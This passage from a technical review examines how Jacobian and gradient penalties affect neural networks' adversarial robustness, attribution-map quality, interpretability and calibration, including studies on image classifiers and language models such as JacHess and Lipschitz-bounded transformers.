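This happens because double backpropagation differentiates the gradient itself. In a ReLU network, the gradient with respect to the input jumps at each kink, and its derivative does not capture how moving the kinks would change the penalty. Gradient descent on the penalty is therefore unreliable. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training failed without a low initial learning rate and an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. These difficulties may partly explain why earlier gradient penalties did so much worse than adversarial training.

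At the clean images, the loss gradient had an average length of 0.31 in both robust networks, compared with 28.7 in the ordinary network. The penalty also reduced curvature, although a gradient penalty can in principle flatten a function while leaving it highly curved. The average ratio of curvature to gradient length was about 10,000 in the ordinary network, 2.15 with the penalty and 2.17 after adversarial training.

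As Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved images a short distance in the direction of an attack, the gradient and curvature grew faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. This agrees with the accuracy figures, in which adversarial training led by only 0.4 points for changes of 1 level but by 4.5 points for changes of 4 levels.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the gradient contributes to robustness, a question Noack and colleagues had raised, but they did not use a robust network as a teacher. They trained a Swin Transformer to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in each image and did not penalise the gradients' size. Its accuracy was 76.8 per cent on clean images and 35.0 per cent under AutoAttack at 4 levels. Because the target maps came from the images alone, this result supports the view that direction contributes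 to robustness.

In another version of the experiment, training aligned only the absolute values of the gradient with the edges. The maps matched, but the network did not become robust. The gradient's sign alternated rapidly between neighbouring pixels, which a map of absolute values cannot show. An attribution map can therefore follow an object's outline even though the network remains easy to attack.

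### Recent tests with noisy data

No AutoAttack evaluation of a Jacobian penalty seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The largest recent experiment with a layer-wise penalty, by Martnishn, used corrupted data instead. It compared the DREG penalty with four other regularisers and an unregularised baseline in 960 training runs, covering four activation functions, eight data sets and five random seeds. All the networks were small, with two or three hidden layers.

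Average accuracy was 77.61 per cent on the data sets labelled clean and 75.19 per cent on those labelled messy. Without a regulariser, it was 77.39 and 74.42 per cent. Spectral normalisation, which limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, had the smallest drop, at 1.81 points. These drops do not measure the effect of corruption alone, because two of the four messy sets involve different tasks from the clean ones. For example, the clean group includes predicting wine quality, while the messy group includes predicting people's income.

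Only two data sets were deliberately corrupted. In the MNIST version, 40 per cent of the training labels were wrong, and DREG was 1.29 points more accurate than the average of the other methods. Wrong labels test whether a network memorises mistakes, which is different from resisting changes in the input. The other set was heart recordings with Gaussian noise ten times as powerful as the signal. DREG's advantage there was only 0.07 points, about the same as its 0.08 on the clean recordings. Martnishn cautions against extending the results to adversarial perturbations without further tests.

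## Measurements of attribution maps, and studies with people

Moshe and colleagues ran what is probably the most direct test of whether a Jacobian penalty improves explanations. They trained the same networks in four ways, scored their attribution maps on seven measures, and attacked them with AutoAttack. The Jacobian penalty acts on the logits, while their own noise-based penalty also acts on hidden neurons.

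### Four ways of training, compared on their maps

Moshe and colleagues used two convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, PreResNet10 and VGG19, and ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten of ImageNet's classes. They gave each network standard fine-tuning. They also retrained it with Hoffman and colleagues' penalty on the logits' Jacobian, with their own penalty on every neuron's response to random noise, and with adversarial training against a seven-step PGD attack. They then computed an integrated-gradients map for every test image and averaged the scores.

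The measures fall into three groups:

- **Stability.** Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the image changes slightly. The local Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the map by the change in the image. Lower is better for both. A third measure, average sensitivity, gave almost the same results as maximum sensitivity.
- **Faithfulness.** The faithfulness estimate is the correlation between the features' scores and the fall in the prediction when those features are removed. Faithfulness correlation does the same for random groups of features. A value of 1 is ideal, and 0 means that the scores predict nothing.
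- **Complexity.** The complexity score is the entropy of the map, which is high when many pixels share the credit. Sparseness is high when a few pixels hold most of it.

| Network and training | Maximum sensitivity | Local Lipschitz | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate | Complexity | Sparseness | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet10, ordinary | 0.0233 | 52.95 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 10.19 | 0.59 | 97 | 0 |
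| PreResNet10, logit-Jacobian penalty | 0.0002 | 20.21 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 10.02 | 0.65 | 90 | 47 |
| PreResNet10, noise penalty | 0.0002 | 10.32 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 9.89 | 0.68 | 90 | 49 |
| PreResNet10, adversarial training | 0.0001 | 19.89 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 9.99 | 0.64 | 79 | 58 |
| VGG19, ordinary | 0.635 | 43.52 | −0.021 | −0.176 | 10.04 | 0.638 | 96.2 | 2 |
| VGG19, logit-Jacobian penalty | 0.002 | 21.89 | 0.000 | −0.133 | 9.94 | 0.665 | 92.9 | 15 |
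| VGG19, noise penalty | 0.004 | 14.96 | −0.007 | −0.076 | 9.63 | 0.744 | 93.1 | 13 |
| VGG19, adversarial training | 0.060 | 16.65 | −0.031 | −0.222 | 9.82 | 0.694 | 94.1 | 42 |

On PreResNet10, all three alternatives raised the faithfulness estimate, from −0.22 to 0.15 with the logit-Jacobian penalty, 0.42 with adversarial training and 0.46 with the noise penalty. On VGG19, the estimate stayed negative and the faithfulness correlation was close to zero for all four networks. A negative estimate means that removing a feature with a high score tended to lower the prediction less than removing one with a low score. The penalties made the VGG19 maps slightly less misleading, but none of these maps is a good guide to what the network relies on.

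Moshe and colleagues conclude that robust models are more interpretable because their explanations are less sensitive, more faithful and less complex. The VGG19 results contradict the claim about faithfulness. The adversarially trained VGG19 was by far the most robust version, with 42 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, but it scored lowest on both faithfulness measures, below even the ordinary network.

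These results fit Moshe and colleagues' hypothesis that resistance to random noise matters more for interpretability than resistance to the worst perturbation. On both networks, the noise penalty gave a better faithfulness estimate than adversarial training but lower robust accuracy. However, Moshe and colleagues did not measure accuracy under random noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether noise resistance was responsible for the better faithfulness estimates.

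### How fair the comparison is

Moshe and colleagues say they retrained the networks to roughly the same clean accuracy, which is true of VGG19 but not of PreResNet10. The three retrained versions of VGG19 are within about a point of each other, whereas adversarial training reduced PreResNet10's accuracy to 79 per cent and the two penalties reduced it only to 90 per cent.

A stronger noise penalty can make a network's attribution maps more faithful but its predictions less accurate. Moshe and colleagues trained PreResNet10 for ten passes through the data with different strengths of the penalty. As they raised the strength from 60 to 1,000, the faithfulness estimate rose from 0.15 to 0.45, while accuracy fell from 93 to 78 per cent. At the strongest setting, both figures were close to those of the adversarially trained network.

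With a strength of 100, longer training also raised the faithfulness estimate, from 0.26 after 10 passes to 0.46 after the 80 passes used in the main comparison. The logit-Jacobian penalty also had 80 passes, but adversarial training had only 40, and it used perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels on PreResNet10, compared with 4 on VGG19. A smaller limit would probably have preserved more clean accuracy, though its effect on the maps is unknown. The paper gives one value per network and no variation between training runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

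The comparison between the two penalties is fairer, because on PreResNet10 they had the same training length and clean accuracy. The noise penalty had a faithfulness estimate of 0.46, against 0.15 for the other, with almost the same robust accuracy. This is likely due in part to its long random steps. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a step of length 20 typically changes each value by about 0.05, or 13 brightness levels. Integrated gradients depend on the network's behaviour along the whole path from the baseline to the image, and removing features also takes the input far from the original. A penalty on slopes at the training images does not directly affect the network's behaviour away from those images.

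The noise penalty's advantage could also come from acting on hidden neurons, but it might come mostly from the logits. Because the normalisation by mean activation cancels out of the penalty, rescaling a hidden layer can shrink its share of the penalty without changing the predictions, whereas shrinking the logits would make correct predictions less confident. The penalty also averages over each layer's neurons, so the ten logits together count as much as a whole hidden layer. Applying the same noise penalty to the logits alone would test this explanation.

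### Stability depends on scale and curvature

The logit-Jacobian penalty reduced maximum sensitivity about a hundredfold on PreResNet10 and about three hundredfold on VGG19. The paper's text reports such ratios as percentages, so they look like reductions of more than 100 per cent, which are impossible.

These large gains partly reflect the smaller gradients that the penalty produces. Making all gradients a hundred times smaller also makes an integrated-gradients map and its changes a hundred times smaller. Maximum sensitivity would then improve a hundredfold even if the pattern in the map were just as unstable as before, unless the maps were first normalized to a common scale. The paper doesn't say whether they were. Results for the two ordinary networks suggest that scale does affect this measure. Their maximum sensitivities differ by a factor of 27, but their local Lipschitz estimates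 are similar, at 53 and 44.

With the logit-Jacobian penalty, the local Lipschitz estimate improved much less, by a factor of 2.6 on PreResNet10 and 2.0 on VGG19. On VGG19, adversarial training had the worst maximum sensitivity of the three alternatives but a better local Lipschitz estimate than the logit-Jacobian penalty.

The complexity scores, by contrast, barely changed, but they are entropies, so the small drop is a moderate improvement. A map that spreads its credit evenly over $n$ pixels has entropy $\ln n$. If the scores use natural logarithms, the fall from 10.19 to 10.02 on PreResNet10 is equivalent to going from 26,600 evenly credited pixels to 22,500. With the noise penalty, the figure is about 19,700. The maps became more concentrated, but a person would still have to interpret thousands of pixels.

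These stability measures don't show how far an attacker could change a map. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) tests this on the same photographs with six attribution methods and two other networks, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. It compares penalties on curvature, since theory suggests that low curvature matters more than small slopes for the stability of maps. An implicit form of curvature regularisation protected the maps about as well as an explicit one and took about a quarter as much computation to train. Replacing ResNet50's activation function after training also made its maps much harder to manipulate, but sometimes made the network much less accurate.

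### What a high faithfulness score means

A linear classifier shows why smoothing can improve faithfulness. If the score is $w \cdot x$ and the baseline is a black image, integrated gradients give pixel $i$ the value $w_i x_i$. Blacking out that pixel lowers the score by $w_i x_i$, so the correlation between attributions and score drops is 1. A network that behaves more like a linear function should therefore tend to have more faithful maps, whatever features it has learned.

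This helps users, because the map then shows more accurately what would happen if part of the image were missing. But it doesn't mean that the network uses sensible features. A linear classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them would have perfectly faithful maps, though someone who looked at them would at least see the problem.

Removing pixels also produces images unlike any in the training data. An ordinary network may respond to the edges of the blank areas as well as to the missing information, and a smoother network may respond less to those edges. Part of the higher faithfulness score could therefore come from steadier behaviour on damaged images rather than from a change in the map of the original image.

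### Adversarial images judged by people

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested whether people found a gradient-penalised network's mistakes more reasonable. Participants judged adversarial images rather than attribution maps. The idea was that an attack follows the network's gradients, so if those gradients are meaningful to people, the altered image should look more like the class the attacker wants.

Ross and Doshi-Velez began by measuring robustness on MNIST, street-view house numbers (SVHN) and images of letters. They compared a network penalised through double backpropagation with an undefended network, one trained with defensive distillation, and one trained adversarially using the fast gradient sign method with perturbations of size 0.3. The penalised network did best against strong perturbations made to fool the other networks. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to the perturbation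 size used in its training, but usually worse beyond it. Images made to fool the penalised network also fooled all the others.

The penalty protected less well against attacks on the penalised network itself. Ross's later thesis describes the gain against these direct attacks as significant but not quite as large as with adversarial training. On SVHN, combining the two defences gave the best results against direct attacks. The two defences also left networks vulnerable to different images, which suggests that the defences work differently.

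Eleven people took part in the study. Each saw 30 altered digits, one for each original digit from 0 to 9 on each of an undefended, a distilled and a penalised network. Every image had caused its network to predict the attacker's target digit. Participants were not told the original digit. They named the two labels they thought a reasonable classifier would be most likely to give, and could also answer that no label was plausible.

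The MNIST attack changes a few pixels at a time, choosing those that raise the target digit's probability and lower that of the other digits. The SVHN attack takes repeated small steps along the sign of the gradient towards the target. In the table, "fooled" means the participant's first choice was the target, and "reasonable" means the participant found the target plausible or could not recognise any digit.

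| Share of images (%) | Undefended | Distilled | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fooled | 2.0 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
| MNIST, reasonable | 26.0 | 23.5 | 41.8 |
| SVHN, fooled | 40.0 | 1.7 | 46.3 |
| SVHN, reasonable | 63.3 | 25.4 | 81.5 |

The penalised network's mistakes looked more reasonable on both data sets, but the evidence is weak. Eleven people each judged ten images per network, giving about 110 judgements per network across the two data sets. The rates are consistent with 50 to 60 judgements per data set, so the 2.0 per cent on MNIST is probably one judgement and the 16.4 per cent nine. For unreasonable mistakes, the difference between the penalised and undefended networks had p-values of 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Unrecognisable images were also counted as reasonable mistakes, so an attack could raise the share of reasonable mistakes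 by making images illegible.

Differences in how much the attack changes the images also complicate the MNIST comparison. The attack continues until the network predicts the target or the attack reaches a distortion limit. An undefended network usually predicts the target sooner, so its images may show the original digit more clearly. The penalised network's higher rate of fooling people on MNIST could therefore partly reflect its greater robustness. On SVHN, where the attack took ten steps for every network, the penalised network fooled people only 6 percentage points more often than the undefended one.

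The participants' comments suggest that the changes differed in kind as well as size. All the written answers described a clear difference between the penalised network's MNIST images and those of the other two networks. Participants described many of the penalised network's images as fairly convincing, but thought that meaningless noise seemed enough to fool the other networks. Larger changes alone would not necessarily produce convincing digits.

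The study did not include an adversarially trained network, so it cannot show whether a gradient penalty has any advantage over that defence. It also penalised the gradient of the average log probability across all classes, which differs slightly from the penalty in the main robustness tests. Ross writes that he would like to conclude that penalised networks are right for better reasons, but that this would need a larger, more rigorous study with adversarial training and more attacks.

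*Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar experiment. Its method combines a penalty on the logit Jacobian with a penalty on the loss gradient that applies only to pixels with low saliency. To choose these pixels, the method computes the gradient at a noisy copy of the image and passes that gradient through a small network trained to make it resemble the image. The selective penalty should reduce noise in the background of the attribution map while keeping its main features.

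Their study also had 11 participants and used the same MNIST attack. With the selective penalty, 20.2 per cent of the images fooled people and 45.1 per cent of the mistakes were reasonable. The figures for the distilled network and the ordinary gradient penalty match those of Ross and Doshi-Velez to the last decimal. New participants would be very unlikely to produce identical figures, so the comparison was probably between two different groups of people. With samples this small, the 4-point gain over the ordinary gradient penalty could easily be due to chance.

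The robustness results of Liu and colleagues also call for caution. In one table, they report 57.6 per cent accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. In another, for the same network size and clean accuracy, they report 53.7 per cent under PGD and 57.6 per cent under the weaker fast gradient sign method. They also observe that accuracy stops falling once the perturbation limit reaches half the pixel range, and take this as evidence against gradient masking. But at that limit an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can stay much above chance. A plateau above chance would mean the attack was failing to find adversarial images.

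### Why maps come to resemble images

Ross and Doshi-Velez also displayed the input gradients. The penalised networks' gradients looked smoother and easier to interpret than the other networks' gradients, but Ross and Doshi-Velez say they cannot make quantitative claims from these pictures. They argue that smoothing the network is better than smoothing its explanation, because averaging away gradients in background pixels may hide the network's sensitivity to those pixels.

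On CIFAR-10, Ross penalised the sum of the gradient's absolute values, a type of penalty that often drives individual values to zero. The network was somewhat more robust than with the squared penalty, but its gradient maps were not significantly sparser.

Etmann and colleagues measured what viewers had noticed by comparing the map with the image. If $\Psi$ is the score of the predicted class, Etmann and colleagues define the alignment of an image $x$ with its gradient map as

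$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla\Psi(x)|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|}.$$

Alignment is the length of the image vector multiplied by the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the attribution map. Multiplying the score by a constant leaves alignment unchanged, so a penalty cannot improve alignment just by shrinking the gradients.

For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, alignment equals the distance to the decision boundary. For the image (3, 4), if the score is $x_1$, the gradient is (1, 0), and the distance and alignment are both 3. If the score is $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, both are 5, the largest possible value, and the map is proportional to the image. The more robust classifier therefore has the map that looks more like its input.

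A constant term weakens the connection between distance and alignment. With a score of $x_1 + 2$, the boundary is 5 away but the alignment is still 3. Etmann and colleagues prove that a ReLU network without such constants behaves like the simple case if the score is the difference between the two largest logits and the distance is estimated from the local slopes. Real networks have constants, so their distance and alignment can differ.

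To test the relationship, they used double backpropagation to train 16 networks on MNIST and to fine-tune a ResNet50 on ImageNet at different penalty strengths. They estimated each network's robustness with three attacks on 1,000 images. On ImageNet, median alignment rose steadily with median robustness. On MNIST it also rose at first, but levelled off in the most robust networks.

The result was quite different for individual images, where alignment and robustness were strongly correlated on MNIST but had no visible correlation in any of the ImageNet networks. For an ImageNet network, how hard a photograph is to attack is therefore a poor predictor of whether its map will resemble the photograph.

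Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how linear the networks are. ImageNet is a complex task, so an accurate network is far from linear, but stronger penalties seemed to make it more linear. The linear part of the difference between the leading logits grew relative to the constant part, which strengthened the link between alignment and robustness. The MNIST networks started out nearly linear, and under the strongest penalties the constant part became larger, at about the point where alignment stopped rising.

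Alignment is an imperfect measure of interpretability, as Etmann and colleagues acknowledge. On MNIST, black background pixels have the value 0, so they contribute nothing to the product of image and map, even though the absence of ink may distinguish a 3 from an 8. Inverting or rescaling the pixel values also changes the measure. A map that exactly copied the image would have the highest possible alignment, but it would not show a viewer which part of the image led to the decision.

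### Whether a clear map reflects the network's reasoning

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) objects that even clear-looking gradients may not reflect how a classifier reaches its decisions. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged for every input, but it changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g$.

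For example, suppose two classes have logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$. The map for the first class is (1, 0). Adding $7x_2$ to both logits changes the map to (1, 7), which suggests that the second input is more important, although it has no effect on the prediction. Adding other functions to both logits could give the same classifier a map that looks like noise or one that neatly outlines an object.

A penalty on the logits' Jacobian discourages the irrelevant term, because the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm is 2 for the original pair of logits and 100 for the altered pair. Double backpropagation, which penalises the loss gradient, has no direct effect on this term. The loss gradient is the same for both pairs because the entries of $p - y$ add up to zero, so the shared term cancels.

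Some of the improvement in logit maps under a Jacobian penalty could therefore come from removing a term that never influenced a prediction, which would make the maps better explanations without changing the network's decisions. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by computing maps from log probabilities, as Ross and Doshi-Velez did, or from the difference between two logits. Etmann and colleagues prefer the difference because a single class score may carry no information about the decision.

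In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) offer a more favourable explanation of why robust networks have gradients that look meaningful to people. They argue that such a network is more robust to changes that leave the data manifold, such as random grey pixels, than to changes along it, such as a different slant, so its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. If the slope is 1 along the manifold and 0.1 away from it, the gradient is only about 6 degrees from the manifold. If the slope away from the manifold is 10 instead, the angle is about 84 degrees and the gradient looks mostly like noise.

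They proved that an ideal classifier, one that makes the best possible use of the data, has this property, and found it in networks trained with a gradient-norm penalty, random noise, or adversarial training. They measured how meaningful the networks' gradients were by comparing them with the gradients of generative models, which learn what realistic images look like. Networks with greater off-manifold robustness tended to have gradients more like those of the generative models.

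This answers part of the objection, because if a penalty brings a classifier closer to the ideal one, the classifier's clearer gradients result from a real change in what it responds to. Srinivas and Bordt also distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" (named for the ideal classifier) and excessive robustness, which differ in gradient quality and accuracy.

However, shortcuts can also lie along the manifold. If most photographs of cows show grass, a change from grass to sand is a realistic variation, and a classifier may respond to it strongly. Its gradient could then show recognisable blades of grass and look meaningful, even though the classifier was relying on the background instead of the cow. A clear map also doesn't guarantee robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' network remained easy to attack even though its absolute gradients followed the edges of objects.

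### Turning smoother networks into formulas

A more demanding test of interpretability is whether a short formula can replace the network. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, tested this on tables of numbers, such as the properties of houses and their prices. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units, then used symbolic regression to find a formula that reproduced its predictions. Symbolic regression repeatedly alters candidate formulas and selects among them. The formulas could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

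They compared ordinary networks with networks smoothed by one of two penalties. One penalized the squared Jacobian of the network's single output at the training examples. The other penalized the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which limits the slope everywhere. They expected smoother functions to be easier to approximate with formulas. They ran 50 trials on each of 20 data sets.

Dhar and colleagues judged the formulas by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the predictions explain. The Jacobian penalty raised the average $R^2$ on all 20 data sets. They report a mean gain of 0.053, compared with 0.036 for the penalty on weight matrices. Their full table gives a mean gain of 0.059 for the Jacobian penalty, but three data sets account for more than half of the total gain, and the median gain is only 0.028. $R^2$ rose from 0.9090 to 0.9105 on data from a power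 plant, and from 0.11 to 0.33 on data about footballers.

An improvement on every data set is unlikely to be chance, but the comparison favoured the penalties because the ordinary network had no penalty to tune. For each random seed, Dhar and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths and kept the one that did best on the training data. Even with the Jacobian penalty, the formulas explained less than 40 per cent of the variation on 12 of the 20 data sets.

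The penalty can also make the network much less accurate. On a data set of Californian house prices, the ordinary network had an $R^2$ of 0.77. A penalty strength of 0.1 reduced $R^2$ to 0.63 and the average Jacobian norm from 34.9 to 0.7. A strength of 1 reduced $R^2$ to 0.43, about the same as symbolic regression achieved on the data without a network. The main experiment also allowed weaker penalties, which may have reduced accuracy less.

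Dhar and colleagues want an accurate formula to use in place of the network, so they test how well it predicts the data. Someone who wants to interpret an existing network needs a formula that matches that network, and adding a penalty produces a different network. Dhar and colleagues also did not compare the lengths of the formulas or ask people to use them, so the higher $R^2$ shows that the formulas predict better, but not that they are easier to understand.

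## Jacobian penalties and Lipschitz limits in language models

Most of the tests so far used images, whose pixel values can change by any small amount, but text can't change this way. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The output has no derivative with respect to the tokens, so researchers differentiate with respect to the embeddings.

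A small step in embedding space usually ends at a point that belongs to no token. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1, 0) and its nearest neighbour, "great", has (0.9, 0.3). A step of length 0.01 from "good" gives the model an input that no text could produce. Replacing "good" with "great" is a step of about 0.32, 32 times as long. The error of a first-order approximation grows with the square of the distance, so it is about a thousand times larger for the swap. Inserting or deleting a word changes the input even more, because it moves every later token to a new position.

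A small Jacobian at the embeddings therefore doesn't ensure that a model responds weakly to real edits. Some edits should change the output, such as replacing "good" with "bad" in the input to a sentiment classifier.

### A penalty on every layer of a language model

The closest counterpart to the contractive autoencoder in language models is JacHess, a method that Jukić and Šnajder (2025) introduced in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*. The noise penalty of Aghajanyan and colleagues acted on a model's output probabilities, whereas JacHess acts on the hidden activations of every transformer block. It adds up

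$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\lambda_1^{(k)}\,\|J^{(k)}\|_F+\lambda_2^{(k)}\sum_{d\in D^{(k)}}\|H_d^{(k)}\|_F\Big),$$

where $J^{(k)}$ is the Jacobian of block $k$'s activations with respect to the token embeddings, and $H_d^{(k)}$ is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of a single activation $d$. The first term penalises slope and the second penalises curvature. The method sums the norms over all tokens in a text.

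JacHess uses random projections to make both terms practical to compute. For the Hessian, it computes the gradient of one activation, multiplies it by a random vector and differentiates the result. Each activation has its own Hessian, and a block of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 activations per token, so JacHess uses only a small random subset $D^{(k)}$ of them.

Jukić and Šnajder tried the penalty in two ways. In one, they added it to the ordinary loss on labelled training examples. In the other, they alternated between minimising the ordinary loss on labelled examples and minimising the penalty alone on 1,000 unlabelled examples, which is possible because the penalty doesn't depend on labels.

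The researchers fine-tuned BERT, three sizes of OPT, and Llama 2 on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark that includes judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases. For the two largest models, they trained only small added matrices and left the original weights fixed. The table gives average GLUE scores for the version with unlabelled data. The last two columns show the scores after the researchers replaced 20 per cent of the tokens with a marker for an unknown word.

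| Model | Ordinary | Jacobian term only | JacHess | Ordinary, corrupted | JacHess, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 | 76.4 | 78.3 | 67.1 | 72.9 |
| OPT, 125 million | 69.4 | 69.8 | 73.9 | 61.3 | 70.4 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 82.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | – | – |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 84.4 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 86.8 | 87.3 | 89.5 | 78.6 | 82.9 |

JacHess improved every model, by 2.0 to 4.5 points. Most of the gain seems to come from the curvature term. The third column comes from an experiment that varied the number of sampled activations. With none sampled, presumably only the Jacobian term remained, and the average gain was 0.4 points, compared with 3.0 for the full method. Scores were highest with 10 or 20 sampled activations per layer and fell with 50, a drop that Jukić and Šnajder attribute to excessive smoothing.

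The effect of the penalty also depended on where it was applied. On Llama 2, the average score was 87.4 when JacHess applied only to the logits and 88.3 when it applied equally to all layers. Weighting the penalty towards the layers that were smoothest before fine-tuning raised the score to 89.5. Weighting it towards the least smooth layers lowered it to 81.9, well below ordinary fine-tuning. The task may require those layers to be sensitive. Jukić and Šnajder compared these settings on the same development sets they used for their main results, so the gain for the best setting is probably slightly overstated.

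The unlabelled data also helped. On Llama 2, the version that used only the training examples reached 87.6, close to the 87.5 from extra language-model training on unlabelled text. The alternating version therefore benefited more from unlabelled text than the standard method did. It took 3.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning when the unlabelled set was as large as the training set, and an estimated 1.2 times as long when the unlabelled set was a tenth of that size.

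### Robustness and calibration under JacHess

The scores on corrupted text overstate the evidence that JacHess improves robustness, because JacHess models also scored higher on clean text. On Llama 2, 20 per cent corruption lowered the ordinary model's score by 8.2 points and the JacHess model's by 6.6. On the larger OPT model, both lost 5.7 points. Only the two smallest models in that test showed a large difference, losing 8.1 points each under ordinary training and 5.4 and 3.5 under JacHess. For comparison, Jukić and Šnajder also tested Hoffman and colleagues' penalty on the logits' Jacobian. The two largest models lost slightly less with this penalty than with JacHess, although scores were lower throughout.

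JacHess also performed best when the researchers added random Gaussian noise to the embeddings. Neither test involved an attacker, who would search for the one word whose replacement harms the model's performance most.

Another test measured how well models trained on one dataset performed on another with a similar task. JacHess beat ordinary fine-tuning on all six dataset pairs for both large models tested. Llama 2's largest gain was 7.1 points, when it was trained to recognise paraphrases among questions from a website and tested on news sentences.

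Calibration improved the most. A well-calibrated classifier is right, for example, in 90 per cent of the cases where it assigns a probability of 90 per cent. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.4 to 1.7 percentage points on Llama 2. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, fell from 0.167 to 0.089. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, but accuracy rose too little to explain a reduction of nearly half.

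Jukić and Šnajder did not train concept probes, compute attribution maps, or measure interpretability in any other way. Better calibration helps users judge how far to trust a prediction, but not understand how the model arrived at it. They also don't report the Jacobian norms after training, so it is unclear how much smoother the hidden layers became.

### Transformers with a guaranteed bound

JacHess reduces slopes at the training texts. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) instead limited how steep a model can be on any input. A standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz bound, partly because the slope of its attention can grow without limit as the activations grow, so the researchers changed the architecture as well as the training.

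They divided the attention scores by a larger constant and removed layer normalisation, which rescales activations between layers. They also changed how each block's result joins the activations it received. A transformer normally adds the two, so a block that merely copied its input would double it, and twelve such blocks would multiply it by 4,096. Newhouse and colleagues used a weighted average instead,

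$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac{1}{N}\,\text{block}(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. If no block stretches differences between inputs, the average doesn't stretch them either. Finally, after every training step they limited the largest singular value of each weight matrix. The limits on the matrices then give a bound for the whole network.

This worked well on a small transformer trained on Shakespeare's text, which reached 60 per cent accuracy at predicting the next token with a Lipschitz bound below 2. It worked much less well on a model with 145 million parameters trained on internet text, which reached 21.2 per cent accuracy with a bound of 10, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. Relaxing the limits on the weights raised accuracy to 36.5 per cent, but also raised the bound to $10^{110}$. Matching the ordinary model took four times as much training text and a bound of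 $10^{264}$.

A bound that large gives no practical guarantee. It ensures that the output changes by less than 1 only if the input changes by less than $10^{-264}$, and the commonly used single-precision format rounds anything below about $10^{-45}$ to zero.

The calculated bound is also a poor guide to how sensitive the model really is, because it assumes that the input to every layer changes in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 16 and divides its second by 16, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true stretch is 1, but the product of their maximum stretches is 256. For ten such pairs in a row, the true stretch is still 1, but the calculated bound is about $10^{24}$.

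The activations suggest that something similar happened in the trained model. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the model with the $10^{264}$ bound and 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case. However, small activations don't rule out a steep slope over a short distance. Measuring the Jacobian's spectral norm at real inputs would give a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, whose true value must lie between that limit and the $10^{264}$ bound.

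Shrinking the logits lowers both a Lipschitz bound and a Jacobian penalty, but it would not improve the low accuracy at a bound of 10.

Newhouse and colleagues ran their adversarial test on small image classifiers, not on language models. They compared two networks that had the same 45 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound stayed more accurate as the perturbations grew, though the networks also used different optimisers, which may partly explain the difference. The lower-bound network also made less confident predictions on clean images.

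### Making a Jacobian sparse instead of small

Every output can depend on every input even when the Jacobian is small. If one output has slopes (1, 1, 1, 1) with respect to four inputs and another has slopes (2, 0, 0, 0), the squared Frobenius norm is 4 in both cases. The second output is much easier to understand because it depends on only one input. The sum of absolute values distinguishes them, since it is 4 for the first output and 2 for the second.

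Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, used this sum to look for simpler descriptions of a language model's computations. They studied one MLP at a time, which is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the MLP's input and another on its output, so that a few features from a large dictionary described each. Ordinary sparse autoencoders make the features sparse but not the connections between them, so each output feature may depend on many input features. Farnik and colleagues therefore minimised

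$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\|y-\hat{y}\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the MLP's input and output, $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{y}$ are their reconstructions, and $J_{ij}$ is the slope of output feature $i$ with respect to input feature $j$. Up to constant factors, the first two terms are the usual reconstruction errors. The number $k$ is how many features each autoencoder may use for a token.

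With about 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries per token. But only 32 features are active on each side at any token, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries matter. Farnik and colleagues derived a direct formula for these entries. In their test, training a pair of autoencoders took 72 minutes, slightly more than twice the 33 minutes for a single ordinary one, so the penalty added little training time.

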